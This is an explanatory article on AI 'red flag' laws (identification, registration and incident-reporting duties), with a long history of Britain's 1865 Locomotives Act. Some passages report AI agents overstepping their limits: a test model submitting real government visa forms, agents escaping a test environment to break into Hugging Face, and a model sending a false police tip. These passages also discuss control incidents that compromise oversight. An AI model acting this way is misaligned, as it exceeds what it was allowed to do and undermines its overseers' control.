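# Red flag laws for AI: duties to identify, register and report dangerous systems

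## What a red flag law for AI is

A red flag law for AI requires whoever builds or runs an AI system to warn other people about it. A developer or operator usually learns of a danger before anyone else does and may have reasons to keep quiet, so the law makes it speak. The name goes back to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, the "Red Flag Act", which put a person on foot with a red flag ahead of self-propelled road vehicles; the computer scientist Toby Walsh borrowed it in 2015 for a proposed law that machines identify themselves. (The American gun laws of the same name, which let courts take firearms away from people they find dangerous, are a separate subject.)

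Three different duties go under this heading.

An *identification duty* requires telling people who interact with a system that it is a machine. If a bank used a voice program on its customer line, it would have to open each call by telling the customer that they are talking to software. The customer could then ask for a human, withhold private information, or hang up. The duty would not require the bank to report the call to any official.

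A *registration duty* is a duty to tell an authority that a developer or model meeting set criteria exists. From 1 January 2027, for instance, a large developer that wants to operate one of the most powerful models in Illinois must have a disclosure statement on file with the state, even if nothing has gone wrong. The state then knows which developers to question and which to contact when a problem starts elsewhere. This duty can come close to licensing, since a developer in Illinois is barred from operating such a model without the filing. Most warning duties let a company operate any system it likes as long as it gives the required warning.

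An *incident-reporting duty* is a duty to tell an authority about a listed dangerous event or behaviour within a set time. In an episode from October 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the US State Department that a model in testing had sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's live website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic reported the event voluntarily, whereas an incident-reporting duty that covered it would have required a report by a deadline. The authority that receives such a report can press the developer for details, call in specialists and alert others, and rival developers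 can check whether their own models do the same thing.

Definitions of an incident differ a good deal. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses a broad one that covers events that did or could have caused harm to individuals, property or the environment. The words "could have" extend it to near misses, and the visa applications would probably count only under a definition that includes these.

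Each of the three duties provides different information, so an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the others. Telling a caller that the voice on the line is software doesn't tell them whether the underlying model once broke out of a test. A state with a complete register of developers may still not find out when one of their models misbehaves.

### Terms

A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, the *model weights*, and only in small part from instructions that a programmer wrote. *Training* sets the weights. Computers repeatedly run the model on huge amounts of text or other data, measure how far each output is from the wanted one, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model, so a stolen copy is a safety problem as well as a commercial loss.

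A *general-purpose model* can do many different tasks competently, such as writing code, summarising a contract and explaining a chemical reaction. A program that only reads mammograms is not one. Lawmakers cannot work out the dangers of a general-purpose model from its intended use, because it has no single intended use. Several laws instead go by the amount of computation used in training, although this is only a rough guide to what the model can do. They count it in FLOPs. One *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would take nearly 3,200 years to reach that number, and ten thousand such chips running without a pause would take about 116 days.

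*Deployment* means making a model available to people outside the company, through an app, a programming interface or a download. *Internal use* is everything the developer does with the model within the company, including tests, research and writing the company's own software. Much internal use now involves *agents*, which are models connected to tools that let them browse the web, run code and fill in forms. The visa applications came out of internal use but still reached a government website.

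### What developers know and governments do not

The case for incident reporting rests on the claim that companies know things about their models that governments do not. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make this case most fully in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They argue that companies might be reluctant to disclose serious events, and that governments need evidence of these events because the technology is changing fast and best practices are not settled. Reports of real events can also resolve disputes that are partly factual, such as how often models evade their controls.

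Arnold and Llerena also argue that a warning duty that begins at deployment begins too late to cover internal use. A developer will probably use its own models sooner and more skilfully than any customer does, and the models it runs internally will mostly be stronger than those it sells. It may also run them with fewer safeguards, especially when testing how much damage a model could do. If companies then use AI to speed up their own AI research, the gap between what insiders and outsiders know grows. Arnold and Llerena were writing just after the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were running partly on an unreleased model, which no outsider could have studied beforehand.

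Companies have ordinary reasons not to report candidly. A candid report says what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer argues that a plaintiff or prosecutor would find this as useful as a safety researcher would. Disclosures in 2026 are consistent with this. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and other firms disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months after the event and in some cases only once independent researchers had found them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. Constantin gives no count, so this is evidence that late disclosure happens but not of how common it is.

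The developer does not always know first, though. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police learned of it in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, and for most of that time Anthropic had not noticed it and so had nothing to report. A duty to report known incidents does little here unless the company must also look for them. Such a duty might even discourage looking. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to assess less carefully or not at all.

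### What American law already required

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer published on 16 September, reviews the federal and state rules that might require a company to disclose an alarming finding about its own model when no AI-specific law applies. It finds no broad American requirement to disclose dangerous behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deceptive conduct that has not yet led to concrete harm. Several older bodies of law indirectly cover some incidents.

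Of these laws, securities law requires the quickest disclosure. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The company itself decides whether an incident is material, based on what matters to shareholders. A model found in testing to be good at designing pathogens may not cause shareholders any financial loss that quarter. The rule also doesn't cover companies without public shareholders. Anthropic filed for its planned stock market listing only in late October 2026.

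*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency that polices these disclosures, spell out which AI events are material. It suggests systematic model failures, major outages, errors that must be put right for many customers, and the loss of an essential outside model. The Commission could issue such guidance without a new statute. But the list mostly covers events that hurt a business, and a near miss in a laboratory would not fit it well.

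Data-breach law is broader in that it applies to any company that suffers a breach, but narrower in that it covers only breaches that expose certain kinds of personal information. All 50 states require companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, of such breaches. Merken and Scarcella note that the details vary by state and that there is no comprehensive federal equivalent, though federal statutes cover some industries, such as health care and finance. If an AI agent breaks into somebody else's system, the victim may have to send out notices, while the agent's developer may not have to because its own records are intact.

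Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company after the fact for unfair or deceptive practices, which could include concealing known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. The Justice Department could try fraud, securities or computer-crime statutes against a company that recklessly or knowingly let its system commit a crime. Either threat gives a company some reason to be honest, but these laws don't specify what to report, to which office, or by when.

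Merken and Scarcella identify a gap in the older rules. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, no effect on investors, no harm to consumers and no industry-specific rule. The visa applications look like an example. The State Department processed none of them and found its systems uncompromised, so it is hard to see which of the older rules would have applied.

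Part of the trouble is that breach rules are written for attacks on computers. In October 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published practices that distinguish cybersecurity incidents from "control incidents". In a cybersecurity incident, information or a computer system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source: an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the controls its operator had set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Such an event counts even if it affects no one outside the company. Hoefer adds that the agencies exclude cases in which an adversary directs the agent, for example by planting hidden instructions in a web page it reads, and that they define near misses separately. A reporting duty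 could use this definition, but the practices are voluntary.

### The position in late 2026

The White House has meanwhile spoken as if companies already had a federal duty to report incidents. On 9 October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by declaring that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" (quoted in Eastland (2026), *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. It named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

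Six days later the task force held its first official meeting, which discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It did give Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, the job of building a system for AI companies to report breaches and other problems. Constantin wrote that by 12 November Michael was describing progress on national reporting standards. The tone had also softened by then. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reports that the task force was encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. The "must" in the October statement is therefore a strong request from people with a lot of informal power. It is unclear whether anyone could punish a company merely for ignoring it.

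Congress is considering red flag bills for AI but has not passed one. A House bill introduced on 25 June would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

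The binding American duties aimed at the most powerful models come from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three that have enacted such laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Because California's law took effect first, its officials have influence beyond the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats their choices in carrying out SB 53 as important for the rest of the country and abroad.

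The European Union's AI Act imposes reporting duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They have applied since August 2025, and the European AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

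## The Red Flag Act of 1865 and what it is used to argue

Critics and supporters of AI regulation both cite the Locomotives Act 1865. Parliament wrote it about twenty years before the petrol car, when nearly all the self-propelled vehicles on British roads were steam traction engines, big farm machines that moved slowly from one job to the next. But people who cite the Act usually picture a man with a flag walking in front of a motor car.

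### What the Act required

Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* is light-hearted but reprints the Act's main rules word for word. The rules covered every road locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", so they later applied to petrol cars too.

An engine needed a crew of at least three, and a fourth person if it pulled more than two wagons. One of the crew had to walk at least 60 yards (55 metres) ahead, constantly displaying a red flag. That person also had to warn anyone riding or driving a horse, signal to the engine driver when to stop, and help horses and carriages get past.

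The driver had to stop at once if the walker, or anyone with a horse, put up a hand. He could not sound the whistle for any purpose or let the engine blow off steam on the road. The engine had to display the owner's name and address conspicuously and carry two front lights at night. The speed limit was 4 miles an hour on the open road and 2 in any city, town or village. Speeding could bring a fine of up to £10. Breaking the rules on crew, flag or lights could bring the same fine, and Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives*, a 1916 trade guide, notes that the owner was liable for those breaches.

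Some of these rules gave information to other people on the road, and others restrained the engine. The flag did a bit of both, because the person carrying it had to walk ahead of the engine, which would have held it to walking pace even if the Act had set no speed limit.

### Why Parliament passed it

The 1865 Act amended a looser one, UK Parliament's *Locomotive Act 1861*, which required a crew of two and allowed 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. The 1861 Act also let the Home Secretary restrict or ban engines in any district where they caused danger or inconvenience, a power the engines' owners wanted removed. The Earl of Hardwicke, who moved the new bill in the House of Lords, complained that local people had appealed to the Home Secretary so often that a valuable means of haulage had almost stopped, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Lord Kinnaird,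 who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, told the Lords he would have to give the engines up if he could move them only between midnight and six in the morning.

Under the bill, engine owners would accept a lower speed, a bigger crew and someone walking in front, and in return the Home Secretary would lose his power over them. Control over hours went to local authorities instead.

Hansard records the fears members raised when the Commons went through the clauses on 26 April 1865. Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, called the engines "formidable affairs in narrow lanes" and said there had been fatal accidents. Mr Fellowes pointed out that an engine could be nine feet wide and a country lane only twelve or fourteen, so a cart coming the other way would be stuck. He proposed keeping engines off roads less than twenty feet wide. Sir William Miles replied that this would shut them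 out of Devon and Somerset, and the amendment failed. Other members worried about weak bridges, about who would pay for worn-out roads, and above all about horses. Mr Henley thought high-bred horses were brave enough to pass an engine but low-bred ones would take fright.

Several members thought the fears were exaggerated. Mr Wykeham Martin said that engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years, and that he had a certificate from the municipal authorities that no accident had occurred. Colonel Sykes believed that heaps of stones at the roadside frightened horses more than engines did. Mr Ayrton doubted the speed limit because a slow engine obstructs traffic for longer, and he almost thought that ten miles an hour would be better than two in London. These members spoke from local experience, some of them with a stake in the outcome, and nobody offered national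 accident figures or a trial of different speeds.

The distance of 60 yards had no better basis. The bill began with "not less than" 60 yards. Fellowes wanted 100. Miles objected that the driver would often lose sight of a man that far ahead, and Bentinck wanted the man immediately in front of the engine. Sir Edward Dering took a view that now seems sensible, that the distance should depend on the road, with 100 yards or more on a straight country road and much less in a town or a winding lane. The Commons then voted by 90 to 32 to make 60 yards the maximum instead of the minimum. Henley remarked that the crew would need a string round their wrists to stay within the limit. In the Lords, the Earl of Carnarvon observed that under the new wording a man could walk five yards ahead and protect no one. The Act as passed has "not less than Sixty Yards", so Parliament must have reversed the Commons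 vote within weeks.

Carnarvon also thought that the penalty, then £5, was too small and that breaches would be very hard to prove. The final Act doubled the fine to £10 but did not make breaches easier to prove.

#### Did the railways lobby for it?

A common explanation of the Act is that railway companies and the horse-drawn carriage trade had it passed to hold back a competitor. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a law review note that draws lessons from the Act for AI, repeats this explanation, relying on a 2015 newspaper article. Both trades certainly had a motive, but the members who named an interest in April 1865 named that of farmers, who wanted the engines on the roads. The strongest objections in the Lords came from peers who found the bill too lenient. According to Hansard, Kinnaird protested in June that the list of names for the Lords committee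 on the bill looked like an attempt "to defeat the Bill by a side-wind".

This doesn't rule out private pressure, which would hardly appear in a debate, but it does make the Act look more like a compromise between farmers with engines and the people who met those engines on the road.

### When the flag went

According to the statutes, the flag requirement ended in England in 1878, though popular accounts differ on the date, and both Lindsey and Mental Floss give 1896. Section 29 of the *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* replaced the paragraph about the flag with one that didn't mention it. One of the crew still had to walk ahead of the engine, now by at least twenty yards, and help horses past "in case of need".

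By then the flag had few supporters. Colonel Chaplin, who introduced a reform bill in 1877, told the Commons that the flag was useless and that witnesses before a select committee in 1873 had said it frightened horses. According to Hansard, another member had heard that the flag was often reduced to a coloured rag on a little stick. He thought even less of Chaplin's proposed replacement, a red hatband with the word "Locomotive" on it in white letters.

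Several things help explain why people remember the later date. The 1878 Act did not extend to Scotland or Ireland, though Scotland got its own amending Act that year. Some English county authorities exceeded their powers by keeping the flag through local byelaws, and West Sussex wanted a second flag behind the engine. On 14 November 1896, motorists drove from London to Brighton to celebrate their new freedom, and Lord Winchelsea is supposed to have torn up a red flag at the start. Lindsey notes that this story is disputed. By then, the flag had been out of English statute law for eighteen years.

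UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* freed motorists from the rest of the system by creating a class of "light locomotives", vehicles that weighed under three tons unladen, drew no more than one other vehicle and gave off no visible smoke or vapour. The earlier Acts no longer applied to them, so they needed no crew of three and nobody walking in front. The 1896 Act let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour but allowed the Local Government Board to set a lower limit, and the Board chose 12. Each had to carry a bell or some other instrument that gave "audible and sufficient warning" of its approach, whereas Parliament in 1865 had forbidden engines to sound a whistle and relied on a man on foot to give the warning.

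The rule that someone must walk ahead lasted longer for heavy engines. The UK Parliament ended it in 1898 by repealing section 29, and introduced new rules on crews and on help for passing horses in its place. Parts of the 1865 Act remained in force after that, and the 1916 trade guide still quoted the Act's rule on lights.

The Motor Car Act 1903 added a duty for owners to register each car with a county or county borough council and display its number. It also raised the general speed limit to 20 miles an hour. After an accident, the driver had to stop and, if asked, give a name, an address and the car's number. This last rule loosely resembles an incident-reporting duty, but the driver gave the information to the other party, not to an authority.

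#### American versions

Some American states passed red flag laws too. The usual example is Vermont's 1894 law, which required operators of steam-driven road vehicles to send a person ahead to warn people with horses. A stranger Pennsylvania bill, quoted more often, would have required motorists who met livestock to stop, take the car apart and hide the pieces behind the bushes. By the usual account, the governor vetoed it in about 1896, so it never took effect. Other supposed rules, such as one requiring motorists to fire a rocket every mile at night, were at most the demands of a farmers' society. They are motoring legend and provide no evidence of how a warning law works in practice.

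### Did the Act cost Britain its motor industry?

The Act is persuasive in present-day arguments largely because of the claim that it ruined an industry. Lindsey writes that commentators then and since have held that Britain lost its early lead to France, Germany and the United States because of a three-decade delay. In a footnote, Lindsey adds that proving this view is beyond the scope of the work, and that it is enough for the argument that people held it. The footnote refers to the April 1865 debate, T. R. Nicholson's history of early British motoring and the newspaper article mentioned above. Because the debate took place before the Act, it can show at most that people expected the Act to do harm.

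There is a good case that the Act did some damage. It required a crew of three, one of them on foot, which made a private car carrying only a few people slower than a horse and more expensive to run. One member told the Commons in 1877 that he hoped soon to see light passenger vehicles running at nine or ten miles an hour, which would have been illegal. Car makers and enthusiasts campaigned hard in 1895 and 1896 to have the rules changed, which suggests the rules were holding them back, and British car manufacturing got going soon afterwards.

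The dates don't fit a thirty-year delay, though. Lindsey places the arrival of Benz's and Daimler's petrol engines between 1882 and 1886. No country had a car industry before then, and the repeal came ten years after 1886. English law required no flag during those ten years, so if the law held the car back in England, it did so through the speed limit and the crew requirement.

The machines Parliament had in mind did well. Chaplin said in 1877 that every manufacturer agreed the use of engines had grown faster in the previous five years than in any earlier period. Another member warned that 12 of the 15 witnesses before the 1873 committee had an interest in making or promoting engines. But those witnesses were asking for looser rules, so they had little reason to hide any harm the existing rules were doing.

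The Act was written for traction engines, before anyone had built a car. Its requirement for a crew of three was cheap for traction engines and close to prohibitive for cars, probably because of how much each carried. The Earl of Caithness, who had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats, told the Lords in 1865 that one engine could draw forty tons and that horse haulage cost ten times as much as steam. Three men's wages are a small part of the cost of moving forty tons, but a very large part of the cost of taking two people to the next town.

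Light steam carriages also faced other obstacles. Several ran in the 1830s but disappeared long before the first Locomotive Act. In 1877 the same hopeful member described one that carried passengers near Glasgow in 1834 or 1835. The trustees of the road raised the tolls, and when that failed they covered the surface with broken stone, which shattered the wheels daily. Eventually a boiler gave way under the strain and killed the passengers.

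Britain was Europe's largest car producer from the early 1930s to the mid-1950s, so it is hard to argue that its industry never recovered from the restrictions. The United States overtook France as well as Britain, so its rise needs an explanation other than British law. The restrictions probably did hold back British motoring for some years before 1896, but the evidence Lindsey cites does not support the larger claim that they decided which countries would lead.

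### Opposed lessons for AI

Lindsey uses the Act to argue against SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Lindsey argues that lawmakers in 1865 faced a real danger but wrote rules for the traction engines of the day, which weighed up to fourteen tons. They set speed limits with no scientific basis, and the same rules later applied to one-ton cars. In Lindsey's view, better brakes, lights and horns could have dealt with the danger at less cost, yet the restrictions took decades to undo. Lindsey concludes that a legislature that regulates AI out of fear, before it understands the technology, should expect its rules to age as badly. Bronwyn Howell, of the think tank AEI, also reads the Act as a warning against premature and inflexible rules.

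The complaint about rigidity is sound. The 1865 Act set a maximum size for engines, normally fourteen tons and nine feet wide, but no minimum, so a light car came under the same rules as the heaviest engine. Parliament took 31 years to exempt vehicles under three tons. The American state laws on frontier AI have had a similar exemption from the start, since they don't cover models below their computation threshold.

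The argument that the Act came too early is less convincing. It was Parliament's second attempt in four years, and members had watched engines at work for longer than that. The first attempt, in 1861, set higher speed limits of 10 and 5 miles an hour, which Lindsey overlooks in describing the 1865 limits as the world's first numerical ones. Parliament seems to have tightened its rules after some experience and then left them unchanged for too long.

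The Act was temporary, but Parliament evidently kept extending it. Hansard's index lists it in debates on bills to continue expiring laws in 1897, 1902 and 1912. A select committee in the 1870s had recommended replacing it with a permanent Act. Lindsey recommends regular review for AI laws. Review is worth having, but the rules for light vehicles changed only once car makers with money at stake pressed for it, because people who might have benefited from a technology that did not yet exist had no lobby.

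The rest of Lindsey's note complicates the moral further, because it also covers the American steamboat laws, which failed in the opposite way. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people were reported dead or missing. That summer Congress passed a law that required inspections but never defined a safe boiler. Detailed standards came in 1852, but local officials enforced them badly. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a poorly repaired boiler and far too many passengers, blew up near Memphis, and more than 1,700 people probably died. Congress did not create a national inspection service with uniform rules until 1871. Lindsey concludes that laws on a dangerous technology need precise standards, expert staff and central enforcement.

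Toby Walsh, who used the Act's red flag as a model for his proposal that machines identify themselves, agrees that the Act was too strict. He keeps the principle that the public has a right to be warned when a new kind of machine appears among them. The two uses of the Act conflict less than they seem to, because Lindsey is mostly concerned with how the restrictions burdened the people who built vehicles, while Walsh is concerned with what those builders owed to everyone else on the road. The Act covers these matters in separate clauses.

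### The Act beside the AI duties

Taken clause by clause, the Act overlaps only partly with the duties that legislatures now place on AI companies.

| Part of the 1865 Act | Effect on the road | Nearest AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag; duty to warn riders | People nearby learned that an engine was coming | Identification duty |
| Owner's name and address on the engine | An injured person could find out whom to blame | Registration duty, though there the details go to an authority |
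| Duty to stop at a raised hand | A stranger with a horse could halt the machine | None in a typical reporting law |
| Duty to help horses past | The crew reduced the danger as it arose | None in a typical reporting law |
| Limits of 4 and 2 miles an hour | Every engine went slowly, whether dangerous or not | A cap on training or capability, which reporting laws do not set |
| Fine of up to £10 | The owner had a reason to comply | Penalties for failing to disclose or report |

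Incident reporting is missing from the left-hand column. None of the clauses above obliged an owner whose engine had killed someone to tell the Home Secretary. Grey told the Commons that complaints about dangerous engines reached him anyway under the 1861 Act, from local inhabitants with the backing of magistrates, and that he had chief constables check the facts. This worked because traction engines did their damage in public, in front of witnesses who could tell what had caused it. When an AI agent escapes from a test environment inside a company, the only witnesses may be the company's own staff, so a reporting duty for AI has to replace the complaints that neighbours made in 1865.

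Any carter could stop a fourteen-ton engine by raising a hand, without proving that it was dangerous, and AI rules have no real equivalent of this power either. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but it would have left control of the shutdown with them. Some authorities have powers to stop a model, but the people who encounter it do not. A customer who learns that the voice on the line is software can hang up but can't stop it from calling other people.

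The Act required a warning flag and also limited speed, whereas most AI reporting laws require only a warning. This difference weakens the Act as an argument against them. Any harm it did to British motoring before 1896 came from the low speed limit and the large crew it required, while a developer that files an incident report can normally carry on as before. The argument is stronger against rules that decide whether or how fast a company may proceed. Part of SB 1047 did this, and the Illinois filing requirement comes close.

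A duty to warn can also slow down the people who must give the warning, as it did when Parliament required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle with a red flag. A developer that had to give an authority thirty days' notice before each release would also have to slow down, even if the authority had no power to object.

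## Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

Of the three duties, the duty to identify AI systems most resembles the original red flag. *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) proposed this duty as a law against machines passing for humans. The proposal is named after Alan Turing, who devised a test of whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation.

### The Turing Red Flag law

Walsh proposed that makers of an autonomous system should design it so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else. The system should also "identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent". Walsh offered this as a summary of intent and expected lawyers and technologists to argue over the definitions. His working definition of an autonomous system was one with some freedom to act independently. A driverless car qualifies because it chooses its own route, even though a person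 chooses the destination.

The first half covers the system's design. Walsh compared it to a 2004 California law that banned the public display of toy guns unless they were clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers would not mistake them for real ones. The second half covers what the system does when it meets someone. A telephone program that has a human-sounding voice but starts by saying it is software would satisfy the second half but arguably not the first. Legislators have mostly taken up the second half, and none of the laws described below bans a human-sounding voice.

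Walsh meant "another agent" to include other machines. If you send a bot to negotiate the price of a car, you want the dealer's bot to identify itself as a bot and not pose as a salesperson, even if no human is listening.

The first of Walsh's four cases was driverless cars, which Nevada had allowed on its roads in 2011 without requiring any sign to other road users. A driver who knows that the car ahead is driving itself can expect it to stop when the light changes and not to push in at a junction. Walsh suggested distinctive plates, like those for learners, or a flashing magenta light, along with a radio signal giving the car's position and speed. The Conversation's *Is that a human or machine driving?*, a shorter version that Walsh wrote as Volvo prepared a trial in Adelaide, adds that Google's test cars had been in about a dozen minor accidents, in nearly all of which a human driver ran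 into the back of the car. Walsh guessed that some happened because the car stopped where a person would have carried on, and a label might well prevent such accidents.

Voice assistants were the second case. When Walsh asked Apple's Siri whether it was a computer, a human or an AI, it gave an evasive answer each time, including "I'm an assistant. That's all that matters." Few adults were fooled, but he worried more about small children and people with dementia, some of whom had been trying out Paro, a cuddly robot seal.

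The third case was online poker. Most sites already banned bots, which never tire and calculate odds exactly, and Walsh thought most players would at least want to know if they were losing to one. He was least sure about the fourth case, computer-generated text, because a program that writes company earnings reports for the Associated Press doesn't interact with anybody. He was content to leave tables of share prices unlabelled but had doubts about match reports, and he didn't specify where the line should be.

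#### Too early, or only for a while?

The main objection Walsh considered was that in 2015 it was far too early to worry, and that raising the problem only added to the hype about dangerous AI. He replied that driverless cars were only a few years away, that people tend to credit machines with abilities and feelings they lack (his students did so with a robot dog), and that a new technology is most dangerous while society is still getting used to it. He also said that machines had already fooled people, but his example was of a person mistaken for a machine, which his law would not have covered. He had assumed that a self-service checkout recognised fruit by software, until a friend pointed out that a human operator was watching by camera. The objection is much weaker now that people routinely talk to software that sounds human.

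Walsh conceded that the law would have some drawbacks, because a machine that passes for human might make better interactive fiction and perhaps a better companion for an old person. He also allowed that society might repeal the law once AI became normal, as it had repealed the Red Flag Act.

The case for repealing a red flag law depends on what the flag is for. If it warns people about something unfamiliar, it loses its use as they get used to it. But someone on a dating site wants to know whether the other person exists, and this is no less important when half the profiles are bots. Walsh partly recognized this when he wrote that once machines drive better than people, we may want to mark out the human drivers.

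### What legislators made of it

#### California's bot law

The California Legislature passed the first American version, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, in 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. It is much narrower than Walsh's proposal. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot does not break this law.

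A prosecutor has to prove all of this. A shop whose sales bot lets customers assume it is a person, but describes the goods accurately, has probably not broken the law, because it has not deceived anyone about the content of its messages. The law also does not cover a bot that flirts with someone to keep them company and sells nothing. It most likely does not cover telephone calls either, because the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account.

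The law firm Perkins Coie notes that individuals cannot sue under the bot law, though the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's general unfair competition law. No enforcement action seems to have attracted public notice in the seven years since the bot law took effect. Settlements and minor cases may have gone unreported, and a law can change behaviour without a prosecution, but the intent test gives prosecutors good reason to pursue other cases.

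A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have fixed most of these problems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) lists three duties for anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously. They would have to make sure that the bot discloses what it is in its first message, answers truthfully if asked, and does not otherwise try to mislead people about its identity. The bill dropped the intent test, covered only bots that a reasonable person could take for human, and let public prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation. Microsoft supported it, and the Assembly passed it 77 to 2. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) records that a Senate committee then held the bill on 29 August 2025, which usually kills a bill.

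#### Companion chatbots

Lawmakers have moved faster on chatbots that offer friendship or romance. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) counted at least six states with new chatbot laws that year, some aimed at deception in general and others at particular uses such as mental health. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York's law on companion chatbots has transparency and safety provisions similar to those California adopted a little later in SB 243.

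SB 243 requires the operator of a companion chatbot to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion is human, regardless of the operator's intent. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the statute doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies disclose anyway. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose, and must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break. National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) stresses that SB 243 also differs from the earlier bot law in letting people sue, so an injured user doesn't have to wait for an attorney general to act.

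#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to Walsh's general rule. It requires the *provider*, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, to design the system so that people learn they are interacting with AI by the time the interaction begins. This duty applies even if nobody meant any harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the official interpretation, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

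The guidelines settle several of Walsh's cases. Siri's answer is not enough, because a notice must do more than refer vaguely to an "assistant". A disclosure buried in the terms and conditions is not enough either. A robot pet that closely resembles a real animal needs a notice. No notice is needed where it is obvious that people are dealing with a machine, but the Commission limits this exception to situations where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. Characters in a single-player video game can qualify, and so can a coding assistant sold only to professional developers. Another exception lets the police use undercover AI agents where the law authorises them, although a public chatbot for reporting crimes must still identify itself.

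The Commission exempts exchanges between AI systems from the rule if their output is not meant to reach a person, so the dealer's bot need not tell yours that it is a machine as long as no human takes part. The guidelines go further than Walsh did by requiring an agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts to disclose whom it is acting for as well as the fact that it is artificial. If its maker can't predict whom it will meet, the agent must identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a human.

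The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI has applied to both old and new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published nine days earlier, postponed several parts of the AI Act. Within Article 50, it gave extra time only for the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on generated content, which systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* gives 2 February 2027 as the date by which different companies' watermark detectors must work together.

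A separate rule for generated text draws the line that Walsh left open. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the review must be genuine and include fact-checking, and any substantial change by AI after sign-off cancels the exception. An automatically generated earnings report would probably need a label unless an editor had checked it before publication.

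#### China

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require disclosure based on the content rather than the conversation. Services that generate text, images, sound or video must add a label people can see or hear wherever the content might confuse them, and a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they don't, but the uploader declares the content to be AI-generated or the platform detects signs that it is, they post a weaker notice that it may be. The measures also forbid people to remove or forge labels. The rules therefore cover services, platforms and users, whereas California's bot law expressly excludes online platforms.

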